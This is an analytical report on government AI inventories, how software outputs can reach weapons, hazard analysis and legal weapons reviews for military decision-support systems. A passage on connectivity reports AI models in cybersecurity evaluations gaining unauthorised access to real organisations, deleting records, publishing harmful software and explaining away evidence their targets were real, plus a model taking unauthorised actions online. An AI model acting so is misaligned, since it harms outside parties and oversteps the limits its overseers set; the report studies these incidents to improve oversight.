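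Vermont's inventory has no field for weapons because the law doesn't require one. The law does require an answer about independent decisions, and in 2022 the answer was "Yes" for all 11 systems. The Vermont Agency of Digital Services complained that the answer would always be yes, since the general goal of AI systems is to make some kind of decision. It proposed recording whether a system can take independent action. The 2025 and 2026 inventories still include the old question in their key, but the individual entries don't answer it, though they do label decisions as "support" or "final". The 2022 answers are a small example of the problem with reading "may be used" too broadly.

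The state has also withheld some information for security reasons. In 2022 the inventory listed CrowdStrike Falcon, a security product, and noted that it could disable workstations and quarantine files. By 2025 Falcon had no entry of its own, and a single entry for "Security Tools" left out the details to protect the state's defences. In 2026 that entry listed foreseeable capabilities as "Not disclosed". Withholding these details may be sensible for antivirus software, but a police force could give the same reason for leaving out a link to a weapon. No entry in any of the three inventories names the Department of Public Safety, which includes the state police. A reader can't tell whether the department has no such systems or has some that nobody listed.

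### California goes from zero to six

For California's first inventory, officials contacted 204 state agencies. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reports that 198 replied and none declared a high-risk system. Those that replied included the Highway Patrol, the Department of Justice and the state's Military Department.

The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave agencies three examples of systems to report, including a statistical model that helps police identify suspects. But it advised agencies that needed help interpreting the law to contact their own lawyers, so each of the nearly 200 agencies could reach its own interpretation.

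CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers state government, soon identified systems that seemed to belong on the list. The corrections department was using COMPAS, which scores prisoners on their risk of reoffending. The Employment Development Department had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people over the 2020 holidays after Thomson Reuters software scored their claims for fraud. About 600,000 of those claims were later found to be legitimate, and the department refused to say whether it still used the software. Legislative staff had also estimated that assessing similar systems across the state would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with there being none. The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters that he knew only what agencies reported. He couldn't fully explain the mismatch, but suggested that agencies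 might have had future systems in mind.

The next inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June 2026. It lists six high-risk systems in use, one in development and one that the state had dropped. The list includes COMPAS and the Thomson Reuters software. As CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) pointed out, the corrections department had been using COMPAS for at least a decade. The rise from zero to six therefore reflects a change in reporting more than growth in California's use of automation.

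The California Department of Technology attributed the improvement to closer questioning, including meetings with agencies. By its own account, it held these meetings with agencies that had already declared a high-risk system. This approach works well for catching mistaken entries, and six of the ten agencies that declared systems then withdrew all of theirs, seven in total. But it is poorly suited to finding systems that an agency never mentioned. The Highway Patrol, the Department of Justice and the Military Department are not among the agencies with listed systems. They may have none, but the corrections department had also declared none the first time.

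One of the withdrawn systems shows how a capability can disappear from an inventory. The California Science Center had declared Avigilon Control Center, a video surveillance program, but withdrew the entry after deciding that the software affected nobody materially and gave no simplified output to guide decisions. It also confirmed that the automated decision features were off and that it had no plans to turn them on. This was probably correct under California's law, but somebody could presumably turn those features on. In its interviews, the technology department checked whether such features were "enabled or used", but it would have learned more by also checking who could enable them.

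California's entries describe the decision, the benefits, the alternatives, the safeguards and the data, but have no field for unplanned capabilities or weapons. A careful reader can still infer some unplanned capabilities from the entries. The Department of Cannabis Control is developing a tool that sends a picture of a package to an OpenAI model, with written instructions to check whether the packaging would appeal to children. With different instructions, the same model could look for something else in the picture. The unemployment fraud software uses location data from mobile devices and offers geographic analysis. Its entry doesn't make clear whether an investigator could use the software to find a claimant, which an assessor would want to know.

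CalMatters noted that California's 2026 inventory omits Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees that 67 departments helped test, and the California State University's contract for a version of ChatGPT. Such tools can fall outside the law because drafting a document isn't a high-risk decision, but they have more possible uses than anything on the list. The state also compiled a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, but its technology department refused to give CalMatters a copy, and its chief information security officer called releasing one an unnecessary security risk. Local governments, which often use AI in policing, don't have to report. The county's person-finding software would not appear in either California inventory.

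### Federal agencies and the Pentagon

US federal agencies inventory AI by "use case", meaning a current or planned use, so a capability that nobody plans to use has no obvious place in these inventories. If the Border Patrol bought the county's software to rescue migrants lost in the desert, an official could fill in the form accurately without mentioning that the same map positions could guide armed agents.

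The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how 23 of the 24 major agencies report their AI. It left out the Department of Defense because it had recently reported on AI there. Readers therefore can't use this review to learn about AI in the department that has most of the weapons.

In April, GAO (2026) reported on how agencies buy AI, including findings on shared lessons that bear on unplanned capabilities. The White House's Office of Management and Budget wants agencies to share what they learn from AI purchases through an online repository that the General Services Administration built. According to a summary on the website ThreatBeat, officials at the General Services Administration itself and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs told GAO that they weren't prepared to do this because their policies didn't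 require them to collect such lessons.

GAO's examples of what agencies could have shared include contract terms on data rights and testing. A buyer without testing rights may have to take the vendor's word for what a product can do. If Homeland Security discovered during a trial that some rescue software could follow a moving person, but nobody had to record it, the next agency to buy the software would have to discover this again, or might miss it. Collecting lessons costs much less than testing every product anew, so the failure to share them looks like one of the easier ones to fix.

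GAO examined the Department of Defense again in October 2026. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Chiara Eisner reports that GAO found AI weapons and other projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to officials. The projects GAO surveyed included weapons for counter-camouflage and target recognition. Eisner also reports that a January memo declared the department would become an "AI-first" fighting force, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has repeatedly dismissed earlier caution about AI tools.

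In its follow-up, GAO counted one of its earlier recommendations on the department's AI strategy as met, because the department had put the principles of GAO's accountability framework into its 2023 strategy and told its components to follow up. GAO concluded that the department was "better positioned" to ensure responsible use. That was a fair judgement about a strategy, but the 2026 finding is about what projects did, and it is less reassuring. The two reviews may have used different guidelines, so they don't prove that the department got worse, but they suggest that auditors should look at projects as well as policies.

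A weapon built to recognise targets is intended for the use of force, so no audit is needed to discover that it could be used that way. An audit would be more useful for planning tools, map displays and search software that a military unit buys for other purposes. Guidelines on responsible AI would help to find ways these tools could contribute to the use of force only if they made project staff consider uses beyond the planned one.

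### What an agency's own account is worth

An inventory entry is good evidence that an agency had to answer a question, and of what it answered and when, but weak evidence about the software. If the county answered "None", an engineer may have tried to make the software follow someone and failed, or the person filling in the form may never have thought about it.

Staff can also give false answers in good faith. If a vendor keeps part of its algorithm secret, as WA ONE's did, the agency can't report what that part would reveal. The missing information has to come from a test or from someone else's experience, so adding questions to the form won't solve this.

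These inventories arguably do more harm than good. They take staff time, and an official "None" may reassure a legislator who would otherwise have worried. This is a serious objection, particularly for weapons, where a false "None" could prevent further checks.

But even California's empty inventory was useful. Because the law required agencies to answer, CalMatters had an official answer to challenge, and the corrections and employment departments gave a different one the next time. The reporting may have contributed as much to that change as the technology department's interviews, though neither account settles this. Without the inventory, the public would have had only scattered facts about COMPAS and unemployment claims, with no official statement to compare them with. Vermont's entries are useful in a similar way, because anyone can compare the traffic-sign system's general capabilities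 with the other uses listed beside them and see that the list is too short.

On balance, poor disclosure is better than none, provided that nobody treats it as a safety check. Agencies could easily improve it by accepting "Unknown" as an answer and allowing "None" only with a note of who checked, which version they checked, and how. The county, for example, might write that a named analyst spent a day with the current version and the vendor's manual and found no way to make the system follow a moving person. That could still be wrong, but a deputy who had used the tracking function elsewhere would know whom to contact about the error.

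## Tracing the path from a system's output to a weapon

An analyst can look for a path to a weapon by tracing where the system's output goes, without seeing inside the AI model. The county's detector outputs a map position, and how it recognises a human shape has little bearing on whether a drone or a deputy acts on that position. Most of the evidence is in network settings, user accounts and what technicians remember, so the county can gather it even if the vendor refuses to discuss its algorithm.

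It helps to draw the system as a graph, with a dot for each person, program or machine that handles the output and an arrow wherever one passes something to another. A path to a weapon is then an unbroken run of arrows from the system to something that can apply force. The analyst can build the graph in this order:

1. List every output, including the ones nobody uses. The county's software produces boxes, scores and map positions, but also a log, an export file and perhaps an alert.
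2. List everything that receives each output, human or machine. Then do the same for whatever those receivers pass on, until the trail ends.
3. Record how each arrow works: the interface, the credentials (the account or key that one program uses to enter another) and what those credentials permit. An account that can send commands to the autopilot matters even if the software has only ever used it to read the drone's location.
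4. Start again from the other end. Find every device within reach that can apply force, including the guns that deputies carry, and note whose instructions its operator or software accepts.
5. Mark each point where a person must act before anything else happens. Write down what that person sees, how long they have, and what happens if they do nothing.
6. Ask what single change would remove one of those people or add a device. Draw each such change as a dotted arrow, with the name of whoever could make it.

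The time available in step 5 is easy to leave out. On the panel that Woodcock summarised, Klonowska said that whether a person has one, three or five hours to decide significantly affects how they can interact with a decision-support system.

A reviewer can use the finished graph to find the fewest changes needed to connect an output to a weapon. Each working arrow counts as zero and each dotted arrow as one, and the result is the lowest total along any route from an output to a weapon. A total of zero means the path exists today, and a total of one means a single change would complete it. This measure is crude, because ticking a box and rewiring a drone both count as one, but it is more informative than "None".

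The graph also helps test the claim that a human is in control. If the analyst removes from the graph everyone who must act, and a route to a weapon remains, the system can trigger the weapon without human intervention. People can prevent this only if every route passes through at least one of them. For example, a coordinator who checks each box on the screen has no effect on positions that leave through the export file.

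### Borrowing from hazard analysis

A graph shows that a route exists, but not how it could cause harm. Safety engineers can study that with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that older methods mostly look for parts that fail, whereas accidents can also happen when every part works as its designers intended.

In one of their examples, US Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and a pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. The designers had made the software substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Apparently nobody involved knew about this feature. Testing the trigger, the software and the missile separately would have revealed no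 fault.

STPA has four steps. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as death or injury, and the hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that would lead to those losses in the worst circumstances. The county might list the hazard "the drone, or someone using its output, directs force at a person without authority". Second, the analyst models which people and machines can command which others and what information comes back, without assuming that people obey. Third, the analyst looks for situations in which each command would create a hazard, and fourth, for the causes. For example, a controller may be wrong about what is happening, or a machine may take an action that nobody commanded.

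According to Leveson and Thomas, a command can be unsafe in four ways. Someone may give it when they shouldn't, or fail to give it when they should. They may give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or they may stop it too soon or keep it going too long. Take the command "fly to this position", for a drone carrying something that can injure people:

- Giving the command is dangerous if the detector has put its box around a bystander.
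- Giving it late is dangerous if the person has walked on and someone else now stands there.
- Continuing it is dangerous if the drone keeps following somebody after the search is over.
- The dangerous omission concerns a different command, the recall, if nobody sends it while the drone is heading for the wrong person.

An analyst who worried only about mistaken detections would probably have thought of the bystander and missed the rest. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to record an unsafe command even if a safeguard should catch it. This is good advice for agencies, which may be tempted to end their analysis once they have named the coordinator as a safeguard.

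STPA needs some adjustment for a public buyer. Leveson and Thomas suggest drawing the system's boundary around the parts its designers can control. For the county, that would exclude the deputies' guns and any partner agency's aircraft, which are what the analyst is looking for. A boundary that includes whatever the output can reach makes more sense.

Leveson and Thomas also distinguish commands from information. A detector that shows a position on a screen informs the coordinator but doesn't command anyone, so an analyst who follows only commands could wrongly conclude that no decision-support system can lead to a weapon. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing the two seldom changes the results, because a later step examines bad information too. Engineers who complete all four steps will reach that later step, but a county official with only an afternoon for the analysis may not.

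How well the method works is harder to judge. Leveson and Thomas report that in all of the many comparisons done, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. But they advocate the method and refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops for details, so it seems fair to discount their claim somewhat.

STPA has a shorter record with AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published scenario about keeping an advanced AI model under control, and found that it could identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) turned STPA into a guideline for AI systems, drawing on three real cases and a pilot with graduate students. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used it to derive a requirement that safeguards match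 a model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. These studies are enough to justify borrowing STPA's questions, but they don't establish that a county official would find more with the full method than by working through the system at a whiteboard with a well-informed technician.

### Three ways to connect the county's drone

Suppose the county's drone carries a camera and a small latch for dropping first-aid kits. The flight controller, the computer that steers the drone, can also open the latch when the drone arrives. The payload is whatever hangs from the latch. The county could connect the detector to the drone in three ways.

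| Configuration | Route from camera to payload | People who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Read by a person | Camera → detector → position → screen → coordinator → pilot → flight controller → payload | Coordinator and pilot |
| One click | Camera → detector → position → screen → coordinator → flight controller → payload | Coordinator |
| Automatic | Camera → detector → position → flight controller → payload | Nobody |

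None of these routes leads to a weapon while the latch holds a first-aid kit. Replacing the kit with something harmful is the only change needed for all of them to lead to one. The number of people who would then have to act falls from two to one to none across the configurations.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) sets out five levels of authority over an unmanned vehicle: (1) receiving its imagery second-hand, (2) receiving it directly, (3) controlling the payload, (4) controlling everything except launch and recovery, and (5) controlling everything. The "authorized entity" that directs the vehicle can be a machine. When a person reads the coordinates, the detector only receives imagery. In the automatic configuration, the detector chooses where the drone flies and, in effect, where the latch opens, which is close to the fourth level.

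The county could move from one configuration to the next without anyone making a decision that felt important. Reading coordinates over the radio is slow, and people mishear digits, so the vendor offers an add-on that puts a "send drone" button beside each box. The technician installs it in an afternoon. The following winter, during a search in freezing weather, the coordinator is clicking the button for every box anyway, so the technician turns on a setting that automatically sends the drone to any detection with a confidence score above 90%.

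Both changes are reasonable, and either might save a hiker's life. They alter only the arrows, and the AI model is the same file throughout. An inventory listing its name, vendor and version would still be accurate, and retesting its ability to find people would give the same results as before.

Under the US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), engineers grade software by how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has over hardware, because it is hard to estimate how often software will fail. The control categories run from 1 (autonomous) to 5 (no safety impact). When older software becomes part of a larger set of connected systems, engineers should grade it again and examine its interfaces. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a newer edition, which an assessor should consult for the current wording.

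If the drone carried something dangerous, the automatic configuration would probably fall into category 1, or category 2 if an independent safeguard had time to stop the drone. The one-click configuration resembles category 3, in which software issues a command that someone or something else must complete. But category 3 also requires redundant, independent protection against each hazard, and a single click by a busy coordinator hardly provides that. The configuration in which people read the coordinates would usually rank lower, but the standard puts software in category 2 if it displays safety information that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.

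A county policy against arming the drone wouldn't remove the path either. Under the standard, engineers can't record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of doctrine, training or warnings. Its order of preferred remedies starts with design changes and ends with procedures and training. The county could replace the latch with a fixed camera mount, but it would lose its first-aid drops. It could instead keep the latch and let the detector's account read the drone's location but not send it commands. That would rule out the automatic configuration until somebody changed the account's permissions.

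Positions can also go to places other than the drone. If the technician forwards them to the regional command system, they may appear on the screens of armed deputies or another agency's aircrew. A deputy would still have to decide to use force, but the positions might reach the deputy without going through the coordinator. The county could keep people reading coordinates for its own drone, and truthfully report that the coordinator reviews every detection before the drone moves, while deputies receive positions that nobody has reviewed.

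### Who knows where the arrows go

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) divides the people around a military AI system into developers, who build it, users, who act on its output, and integrators, who fit it into existing systems and organisations. This division fits the drone example well, although the paper is about decisions to go to war, a very different setting from a county search team's, and argues from history and theory without measuring how integrators perform.

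The developer probably doesn't know that this customer's drone has a latch, and the coordinator may not know that positions go anywhere but the screen. The technician made every change in the example, installing the add-on, creating the accounts and turning on the forwarding, so an assessor with time for only one interview should choose the integrator.

Agencies can easily overlook the integrator. Müller and colleagues observe that integrators go unnoticed as long as they do their job well, and that when something goes wrong people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error". They add that the EU's AI Act concentrates on providers and deployers, roughly the vendor and the agency.

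Integrators may also keep quiet about what they know. Müller and colleagues warn that users often outrank integrators, can overrule their decisions, and can dismiss those who are outside consultants. A contractor who depends on the sheriff's goodwill might not volunteer that the sheriff's latest request created a path to a weapon. The assessor should therefore talk to the integrator without the customer present, and get the configuration files and list of accounts before the contract ends.

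Sometimes there isn't one integrator to ask, because three contractors may each have built one link, with nobody responsible for the whole route. Many online products let a user connect two services by approving a request, so the coordinator could become an integrator without noticing. Müller and colleagues recommend organised discussions between integrators and users during the work and later maintenance. For a county, this could mean showing the coordinator, the technician and someone from the regional command system the same graph and asking each what is missing.

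### When "not connected" is wrong

Even capable integrators can be mistaken about a connection. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published a detailed account of four such cases. Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability by having them break into fictional targets. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Four models then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. One downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

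An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments, which made it the integrator. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that neither company knew about the open connection until the review that July, and attributes the error to a misunderstanding between them. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

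The incidents were hard to find even when Anthropic was looking for them. Its first review covered about 141,000 test runs and identified three. The review missed a set of runs that also had internet access, which staff found only in August while collecting records for an independent investigator. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A county has no comparable archive and would probably have to rely on whatever its network equipment had recorded.

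Accounts differ on what went wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for AI tests, since one vendor built all the environments. Anthropic's first account similarly called them closer to operational failures. By September the company had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, explaining away evidence that their targets were real and pursuing the task recklessly. Both explanations seem right. But Anthropic still believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and an agency can check what a system is connected to far more easily than a model's judgement.

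The conditions were extreme, because Anthropic had asked the models to break into things and had removed some of their usual safeguards. The county's detector would never look for an open connection. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often an agency's paperwork is wrong about its links, but they strongly suggest that two technically expert companies with strong reasons to keep a system isolated can both wrongly believe that it is. A county clerk who writes "not connected" on a form has less basis for saying so than those companies did.

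Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every test, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A county's form could likewise have one line for what the rules forbid and another for what somebody has checked.

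The Department of Defense's guide has a stricter version of this principle, that operators should consider an unmanned system unsafe until they can verify a safe state. In 2007, the guide compared its principles with more than 115 existing policies, standards and similar documents and found that none addressed this one. The principle is still a good default for a form, where the answer to "is it connected to a weapon?" should stay "unknown" until someone has checked.

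One way to trace the path is to send a harmless marker through the system. With the drone grounded and the latch empty, the technician could enter a made-up position in the middle of a lake and see which screens, logs and machines receive it. If it turns up on a deputy's tablet, the analyst has found a connection that may not be in any document. The marker will miss any link that isn't working that day, so the technician should also compare each account's permissions with what the software needs.

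### What tracing misses

A link may be switched off during the check, or open only in an emergency. Other links may not appear in any official record, such as a script on someone's laptop that copies positions into a shared folder. The county also usually can't trace links beyond the systems it has authority over. The regional command system may pass positions to agencies that the county has never dealt with, and its administrators may decline to say which. The analyst should then draw an arrow to a dot labelled "unknown", because leaving it out would make the graph look complete.

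General-purpose agents, which are language models that can operate other programs, are even harder to trace. The county's detector has a short list of outputs, but an agent can send whatever its tools accept. A user may be able to add a tool in a minute, so a graph of what the agent does today could soon be out of date. Tracing everything its accounts permit is safer, although an agent with broad access will then seem to have a route to almost everything.

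Documented connections can also cause problems, because knowing that a connection exists doesn't show how a system will use it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. According to Anthropic, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

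Anthropic is previewing a shared specification for AI agents to operate physical devices safely, with a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers. The specification could make links between agents and machines easier to inspect, but it would also make them quicker to add, so an assessor should treat any compatible device on the same network as one change away from the system's control.

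Finally, people can pass on an output themselves. A dispatcher can read a position to a deputy over the phone, or a volunteer can photograph the screen. This requires no interface or permission, may leave no log, and can happen even when the two networks are separate. The analyst can't map every possible conversation but can record who both sees live positions and speaks to armed units. In a small county, that may be a single night dispatcher.

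## Legal reviews of military decision-support systems

Tracing connections can reveal a path to a weapon, but not whether anyone may lawfully use it. Armed forces are supposed to settle that through a legal weapons review, in which a state checks whether it can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires this review. The requirement doesn't apply to a county, but an army might buy the county's person-finding software, and lawyers disagree about whether the army would then have to review it.

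### What Article 36 requires

A state must review a new weapon, means or method of warfare during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption" and determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) counts more than 170 parties to Additional Protocol I, but cites a 2019 article reporting that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews.

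The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, which contains Article 36, but both review weapons. The US does so as a matter of policy, and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that the duty also follows from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must "ensure respect" for the law of war. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield. By this argument, the US also has a legal duty to review weapons, but it is narrower than the duty under Article 36, which applies as soon as a state studies a weapon and covers all the international law that binds the state.

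A reviewer first decides whether Article 36 applies, then looks for a specific ban or restriction on the item, and then considers the general rules. These include distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain) and precautions to reduce that harm. The reviewer can approve the item, reject it or attach conditions. In Buchan's example, an armed driverless vehicle tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those findings into a checklist for commanders.

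Reviewers don't have to be engineers, but they need to understand the test results, and AI makes this harder. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". The training data may leave out conditions the system later encounters, and an enemy may alter a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle.

Under Article 36, a state that buys a weapon must review it itself and can't rely on the vendor's opinion or another state's. Most of the civilian disclosure laws are less strict on this point, because they let agencies repeat much of what vendors tell them.

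### Why advice may fall outside the duty

The Protocol doesn't define weapons, means or methods of warfare. Lawyers generally take a weapon to be an instrument for carrying out attacks, and many states also review the wider "weapon system". The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, would consider a targeting sensor when reviewing the missile system it belongs to. By contrast, a 1979 US Army regulation covers only components that directly cause injury or damage.

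Software that only advises has no such effect. Unless it is part of a weapon system, Article 36 applies only if it is a means or method of warfare. One common definition of a means covers equipment that isn't itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Software that lists suggested targets could count as a means, depending on how direct the impact has to be. A method is a general way of using weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing, rather than a particular unit's tactics. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that autonomous weapons clearly need a review, but that it is less clear whether decision-support systems do, and that neither states nor experts have addressed the question systematically.

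### Klonowska's four criteria

Klonowska, who also proposed the broad test for "decision making" systems, has made a detailed case for reviewing decision support. She examined how states themselves understand weapons, means and methods, and derived four criteria:

1. The item poses a challenge to the application of international humanitarian law (the law of war).
2. It is integral to military decision-making.
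3. It has a significant impact on military operations.
4. It contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

A state should not use an item that meets all four until it has carefully examined the item's legality. Klonowska argues that support software helps produce an attack even when a person gives the order, because it belongs to a long chain of human and machine decisions. She would treat Article 36 as a review of "technologies of warfare".

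Suppose an army buys the county's detector to guide strikes. The software marks anything shaped like a person, so it can't tell a soldier from a farmer, which poses an obvious challenge to the rule of distinction. If drone crews rely mainly on its markings to choose where to strike, it is integral to their decisions. If the army uses it on every patrol, it significantly affects operations, and the positions it supplies contribute to offensive strikes. The army should therefore conduct a legal review of the detector.

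If the army instead buys the same software only to recover its own wounded, the detector contributes to no offensive capability and needs no review. The criteria work well for sorting known uses, but a reviewer who applied them only to the stated purpose would miss the strikes that the software could also guide.

### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that states agreed to review weapons, means and methods of warfare, and a scholar can't add "technologies" to that list. In reply, Klonowska relies on what states have done since. Germany's definition of methods includes planning, concepts and doctrine, and the UK's includes military doctrine. She argues that, under the usual rules for interpreting treaties, such practice can help to settle a term's meaning even if some parties take no part, as long as they haven't expressly objected. This is a good reply to a state that already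 defines methods broadly, but it is weaker as an account of what all the parties are obliged to do, because so few of them are known to conduct reviews at all.

A second objection is that advice isn't a means of warfare. A map can mislead a gunner, but the gunner still decides to fire and remains responsible. Klonowska replies that the difference between supporting a decision and making one is a matter of degree, and she cites research on automation bias to question how independent the human decision is. Her reply is more convincing for software that ranks targets than for software that displays a map, because an officer can compare a map with the ground but may never see what the software left out of a ranked list, or why.

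There could also be too many reviews. Modern forces use software at almost every stage of an operation, and a small legal office could spend all its time on planning tools. Klonowska would probably reply that an item has to meet all four criteria, which rules out payroll, most logistics and ordinary navigation. Buchan also accepts a lighter review while a state is only exploring an idea. But deciding what counts as "integral", "significant" or "critical" takes judgement, and the ministry that wants the software makes that decision. The county's form had the same problem with "may be used". In both cases, it would help to require whoever answers "no" to explain why in writing.

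A review before purchase is a better time to ask how the software was trained and how often it is wrong, even though commanders have legal advisers, whom the Protocol requires states to make available. An adviser usually considers a particular attack, often quickly, and may be looking at the output of the same software.

### Where Buchan agrees and differs

Buchan also concludes that states should review software that supports targeting, but by a more direct argument. Buchan argues that a system that collects and processes information people use to select targets is a means of warfare because it directly affects offensive capability, while software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate is not. By this test, Buchan classes three Israeli systems that reportedly help to identify or locate targets as means of warfare, even though people make the final decisions. Buchan reads Klonowska as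 implying that decision support can be a means of warfare, but as ultimately needing to show only that it is a method of warfare.

The two approaches would probably treat simple equipment differently. A laser rangefinder supplies information for targeting and makes an attack more effective, so Buchan's test seems to cover it. Klonowska's criteria probably don't, because a rangefinder poses little challenge to the law of war. Her criteria suit a legal office with few staff better, while Buchan's test is easier to apply because it has fewer terms to dispute.

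According to Buchan, a state that is studying a system for law enforcement must also conduct a review as soon as it determines that the system has a military application. One example is surveillance software for domestic policing that officials decide would be useful in war. Officials could decide the same about the county's detector, and the duty to review it would begin even if nobody had changed its code. But someone has to make that determination, and an army unit that borrows the county's drones for a weekend exercise might never consult a lawyer.

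On balance, the case for reviewing software that nominates or ranks targets is persuasive. Such software affects who gets attacked at least as much as a missile's sensor does, and several states already review the sensor. The case is much weaker for general planning tools, which are only loosely connected to any particular attack.

### How autonomous weapons and decision support compare

Blanchard and Bruun divide military targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing how to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase. Decision-support systems can be used in all four, although their use in setting high-level goals is probably still more an aspiration than a reality. The table summarises their comparison.

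| | Autonomous weapon system | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Executes targeting decisions | Informs people who make them |
| Phases | Carrying out the mission | Potentially all four |
| How an error causes harm | Directly, unless something stops the attack | Indirectly, if a person accepts the output and acts on it |
| When users judge legality | Before activating the system | While drawing on its output |
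| Main legal concern | Whether users can foresee and control its effects | How far users may rely on its output |
| Article 36 review | Clearly required | Unclear |

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to both, and people remain legally responsible. In either case, it can be hard to work out who was responsible, because designers, commanders and operators all made decisions that contributed to the result.

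A system can move from one category to the other, as the Patriot does when its crew changes mode, or as a support tool does in effect when its operators approve its outputs without checking them. Blanchard and Bruun also cite experimental programmes that connect decision support to fire-control systems, so that the software automatically cues a weapon for the user. A reviewer therefore can't rely on the label. A review of a support tool also has to consider its operators, since an error does no harm if they reliably catch it.

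Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for international policy. States could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, which would draw on a decade of expertise. But states in those talks have mostly avoided singling out AI, and they would have to either limit the discussion to the tools closest to weapons or take on a much larger subject. A separate process could cover more, including surveillance and human rights, but would cost more and might produce rules that conflict with those for autonomous weapons. States could also take no specific approach, which is flexible but likely to produce only general principles.

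They recommend that states consider a dedicated process but do not say it is required. The risk that such a process would create conflicting rules deserves more weight than its cost. If a setting can switch a system between two roles that have separate rules, a state could choose the easier rules by describing the system in its default mode.

### The US directive and the Senate bill

The US Department of Defense governs autonomy in weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system and calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The department has since adopted its "AI-first" policy, so an assessor should check for amendments to the 2023 text.

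Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defense before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons with no mode designed for autonomous operation, and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. They also cover autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

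A pure support tool doesn't need this approval, because the directive covers only weapon systems. It probably doesn't need an American weapons review either, since Buchan reports that the US reviews only weapons and weapon systems. An American unit could therefore use the county's detector to help choose targets without either the approval or the review, although the law of war would still govern each attack.

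A bill in Congress would put much of this system into law, but it would not require a review of a pure decision-support tool. Senator Schiff introduced S. 4697, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), on 8 June. It applies to systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", but only if they are autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems. As introduced, the bill exempts unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons from its design rules and its senior review. It also exempts any system with the "sole purpose and outcome" of identifying potential targets.

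The word "outcome" could limit that last exemption. If an identification tool also ranks targets or sends them to a launcher, its makers can hardly claim that identification is the only result. The exemption also leaves the bill's testing section in force, so an identification tool in a weapon system would still need realistic tests, including an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". That analysis is closer to looking for unplanned capabilities than anything in Article 36.

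The bill is also stricter than the directive about semi-autonomous weapons that could be made to operate autonomously. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior approval if it has no mode *designed* for autonomous operation. The bill exempts it only if it is "without capability to function as an autonomous weapon system". If a technician could remove the human operator by changing an existing setting, the weapon would seem to need senior review whatever its designers intended. Lawyers could still argue about whether a capability that needs a software update counts.

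### Britain's JSP 936

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is a UK Ministry of Defence directive for defence projects that include AI, and it directly covers decision-support tools. Its examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance and tools that develop possible courses of action. It excludes search engines, predictive text on phones and office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot where the material they produce carries little risk.

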